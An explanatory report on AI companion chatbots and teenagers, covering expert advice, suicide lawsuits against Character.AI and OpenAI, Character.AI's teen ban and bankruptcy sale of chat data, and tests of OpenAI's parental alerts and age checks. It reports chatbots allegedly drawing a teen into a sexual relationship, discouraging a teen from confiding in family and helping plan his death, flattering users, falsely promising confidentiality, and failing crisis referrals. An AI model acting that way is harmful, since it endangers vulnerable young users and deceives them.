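Common Sense Media and the Jed Foundation say nobody under 18 should use AI companions, and the Jed Foundation advises young adults to avoid them too. Neither denies that a companion can help. Common Sense Media grants that Character.AI can let teenagers raise things they aren't ready to discuss with anyone they know, and can offer decent guidance on friendship and peer pressure. But it argues that nobody can separate the good from the bad, because the character that helps a teenager prepare for a hard conversation will also discuss almost any other subject the teenager raises. In its view, the risks outweigh the benefits because the age check is also weak,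 the company profits from attachment, and the user is still learning how relationships work.

This reflects the view that unproven benefits don't justify the risk to teenagers. Brainstorm's founder, Nina Vasan, says in Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) that she prescribes only medicines that have gone through years of clinical trials, and that AI therapy for developing brains should meet the same standard.

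The Child Mind Institute recognizes that teenagers already have these products. Its psychologist Megan Ice says that telling them "Don't do this" doesn't work well at a rebellious age. She also sees benefits for teenagers, who can use a chatbot to explore questions of identity that might not feel safe to raise at school, or to invent a character with an elaborate history. To counter overreliance, she suggests that teenagers try things themselves first, for instance by drafting an apology to a friend before asking AI for one. Teenagers at Linda Charmaraman's youth and media lab at Wellesley College build their own AI companions and practice thinking critically about them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

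Some teenagers say companions comfort them. In *Despite risks, Hong Kong teenagers turn to chatbots for counselling* (Global Voices, 2025), Sarah, a 16-year-old in Hong Kong, said she would never cry in front of anyone or seek help. When she was low, a companion offered kind words and said it wished it could hug her. "And then I'd be comforted, technically," she said. James Johnson-Byrne, a 16-year-old in Philadelphia, got a more mixed result. He told Alaimo he had asked a companion what to do about two friends who were arguing. It told him to separate them, which ended the argument, but the friends now hardly talk.

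Research has not established whether companions ease or worsen loneliness. Common Sense Media points out that one study often cited in favor of companions lasted a week, that loneliness fell most on the first day, and that people who had used no companion followed a similar pattern. As evidence against companions, it cites a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialized less. But as with the surveys, loneliness may have led people to chat more, rather than the reverse.

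The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Child Mind Institute mostly discusses chatbots in general and does not recommend companion apps, while Common Sense Media accepts AI for homework and wants parents to talk with teenagers without judgment. A family could ban Replika and still discuss what a teenager asks ChatGPT. How teenagers respond to a ban remains in dispute. A ban protects those who comply from the failures that the testers found, but if many carry on in secret, their parents lose the chance to notice trouble.

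None of the guides cites a trial showing that its advice works. Neither bans nor Ice's warning about them has that support. The advice reflects the judgments of clinicians and advocates, some of them based on experience with phones and social media. Explaining the chatbots' design to teenagers may not be enough. Dave Anderson of the Child Mind Institute says most teenagers already know that chatbots are flattering them. Johnson-Byrne had noticed that his companion always seemed to agree with him, but he still forgot at one point that it wasn't his friend. The advice to find a person in a crisis has firmer support, because the tests show how often a chatbot can fail a user who has openly mentioned suicide.

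## Lawsuits, age limits and safety measures at the chatbot companies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. Garcia alleged that the app's characters had drawn him into a sexual and emotional relationship that led to his death. Jargon mentioned this Florida case in her column on Troodi.

Character.AI expressed its condolences and later argued in court that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' messages. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the suit on that ground at such an early stage. Google said it had no role in designing or running the app, though Character.AI's two founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them.

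In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, also sued. She had died by suicide in November 2023, before Setzer. Her parents alleged that she told a Character.AI character about her suicidal thoughts, and that the app neither alerted anyone nor ended the conversation. The company said it took safety seriously and had invested heavily in it.

The third case concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, his mother, Maria Raine, told NBC News that the chatbot "doesn't do anything" although "it knows that he's suicidal with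 a plan."

OpenAI denied responsibility, telling the court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. If the count is right, ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger, which supports his mother's complaint as much as the company's defense. ChatGPT had no way to tell his parents.

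In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle multiple lawsuits without disclosing the terms, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant no jury weighed the chat logs against everything else in the children's lives. OpenAI was not a party to the settlement and still faced several lawsuits over harm to young people when it launched a teenage version of ChatGPT that August.

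### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI originally accepted anyone who gave their age as 13 or older (16 or older in the European Union). On the day Garcia sued, it announced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more restrictive language model for teenagers. Common Sense Media's testers still got harmful replies on teen accounts.

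On October 29, 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower over the following weeks. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC he hoped the step "raises the bar for everybody else."

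Such a ban depends on knowing who is under 18. The company said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also reported doubts about how the age checks would work.

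Character.AI replaced chat for teenagers with Stories, which Roth called a more "structured" experience in *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*. The user picks characters and a scenario, then steers the plot through choices. Teenagers can still spend time with a favorite character, but they can no longer message it about their own lives and get a reply.

The Kentucky Attorney General argued in an early 2026 complaint against the company that the ban was incomplete because minors could still use Stories to set up romantic scenarios between characters. That objection is fair if the concern is sexual content, but it is less relevant to the harm alleged in the Peralta case, where a child confided in a character and nobody else found out.

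Georgia Wells reported in The Wall Street Journal on young users saying tearful goodbyes to characters they were about to lose. Their grief is evidence of how attached they had become, and both advocates and critics of the ban could cite it. The ban was riskiest for the teenagers who relied most on a character for comfort. Common Sense Media advises parents against demanding that a teenager stop at once, and Character.AI gave its users 27 days, with a shrinking daily limit. That made the change less abrupt, but teenagers with nobody else to talk to needed someone to replace the character more than they needed the extra weeks.

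### Bankruptcy and the chat histories

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Neither source shows how much of the loss came from turning teenagers away, and the company would have had to pay to run its chatbots and defend the lawsuits anyway.

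Character.AI's assets in bankruptcy included what users had written to its characters. The records cover over 21 million accounts in the United States, and minors had registered at least 2.1 million of those. Each account's chat history is linked to a profile, an IP address and any risk score the company had given the user, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Some of the chats concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and some were with characters posing as therapists. In one test by consumer groups, such a character said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

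The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed terms on November 23 and asked the court to reject them. They pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information for money. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow that policy or delete data when users asked, and could have resold the chats. The attorneys general argued that any sale must leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

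They also objected to the bidder. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on November 13, and Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid the next day. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge let the bid stand only if the company named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

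Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of the company's technology, but not the app or the chats. The company announced the result on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said the buyer would keep the platform running but would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close it around December 31.

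Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but it doesn't cover every chat that a minor wrote. A 14-year-old who registered as an adult has an adult account, unless the company's age checks caught it. Someone who confided in a character at 15 in early 2023 is now an adult. The attorneys general had asked for protection for chats that users "created when they were minors," which would also include chats by users who have since become adults.

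The buyer will also get the AI models. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the company may have built its core assets from data it had no legal right to collect or use, and that the court should pause the sale until it finds out whether this is true. Removing a child's account from the sale would not remove what a model had already learned from that child's chats. But a long pause could leave little for the company's creditors, because at the reported rate of loss, the winning bidder's cash would cover about three months of operations.

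### OpenAI's parental alerts

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but tried to change what happens when they are in trouble. In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, it introduced parental controls. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice mode, image generation or memory of past conversations. If the teenager unlinks the accounts, OpenAI notifies the parent.

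The most important feature is the safety alert. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be in danger, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent. The parent receives a warning but not the conversation, which gives teenagers more privacy than Troodi, whose logs parents can read. As with Sonny, people judge the most serious messages. In August 2026 OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders as part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for accounts it knows or believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds.

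Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after that launch for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, using the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts so that differences in the replies would reflect OpenAI's changes. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, and some protections had become worse. OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT over the same weeks, so the new mode may not be the cause. ChatGPT also still talked like a friend when a tester treated it as a person, although OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid it to imply that it has feelings.

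The Institute rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" for everyone under 18. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had rated it the less severe "High Risk." According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*, the organization had worked with OpenAI to develop the controls, so it is very unlikely to have been hostile to parental controls in general.

The finding that drew the most attention was that 450 prompts produced only two parental alerts. That ratio may make the system look worse than it is. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) noted that psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, and a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each of them. It is more telling that testers used more than a dozen newly linked accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered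 eating for up to an hour, and no parent account received anything.

OpenAI replied that linking two accounts can take several hours because it first checks that the adult is the parent. Once they are linked, it aims to send alerts in under an hour. The testers answered that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than three hours. They had received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of a message.

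Another test casts doubt on both explanations. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, set up four pairs of linked accounts in four countries and waited at least a day before testing them. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian ones received nothing in the five days after testing ended. A delay in linking can't explain the missing warnings after a full day, and a lack of history can't either, because the two accounts that did set off alerts were just as new.

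Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. But all four testers asked the same 30 questions, so the difference in results suggests that chance, the country or the judgment of individual reviewers affects whether a parent gets an alert. Parents who have linked accounts therefore can't be sure that nothing is wrong just because they haven't received one.

### Guessing a user's age

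None of these protections apply to a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult. Since January 2026, the company has used a machine-learning model to estimate which users are under 18. The model's inputs are how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and what age they have stated.

It did not work in the Institute's tests. Accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version for days, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Test accounts are hard for such a model to classify because they lack the months of homework questions and after-school activity that would identify a real teenager. Even so, a 13-year-old who states their age should be the easiest to identify.

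In October 2025 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, announced controls that would let parents block a teenager's private chats with all of its AI characters or with particular ones, and see which topics the teenager had discussed. In January 2026, before those controls were widely available, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. The suspension covered users who had given a teenager's birth date and users whom Meta's age-prediction software flagged as likely teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

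Like Troodi's reports, a list of topics gives a parent something to talk about, but it is a poor warning system because the parent has to check it at the right time. Common Sense Media tested Meta AI before both measures were introduced, so its tests do not show whether teenagers are safer now. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* that Meta also agreed in August 2026 to sweeping changes to protect children on its platforms.

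### The argument over bans and age checks

Some lawmakers want to make bans compulsory. In October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its own ban, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to prohibit AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The case for such a law draws on the failure of voluntary measures, including Character.AI's teen model and OpenAI's alerts, which both failed in tests. Many parents can't make up for these failures because they don't know that their child uses chatbots. Supporters want age checks because children can get around a ban that relies on a typed birth date by lying about their age.

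The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argued against both bans and mandatory age verification in August 2026. One serious objection to age checks is that they burden adults. Suppose an app has 20 million accounts registered to adults, 1 million of which belong to minors. A model that catches 90% of those minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults will flag 900,000 minors and 950,000 adults. The company must then ask all of them for an identity document or a face scan, or leave the 950,000 adults in the teenage version.

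Many people would rather not hand a passport to a chatbot company, and the Character.AI auction gives them a good reason. A company can collect information under one privacy policy and go bankrupt a year later. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring an outside service to confirm only that a user is over 18 and then delete the document. The service could still break the rule or lose the data before deleting it.

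Companies can enforce age limits on a large scale. Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s in Australia, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. But that number doesn't show how many under-16s Meta missed, or how many people it blocked by mistake.

A ban also takes companions away from teenagers who benefit from them, such as the 16-year-old in Hong Kong who would not cry in front of anyone. How much that matters depends on what they do instead. If most of the teenagers who lost Character.AI turned to friends or lost interest, the ban did them little harm and probably some good. If they moved to apps with weaker filters or lied about their age, it may have left them worse off. Researchers could find out by surveying former users, and lawmakers would learn more from that than from another round of product tests.

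If a ban on minors covered only companion apps, most adults would avoid an age check, because far fewer people use Replika than ChatGPT. But such a ban would not have protected Adam Raine, whose parents say he confided in ChatGPT after first using it for help with schoolwork.
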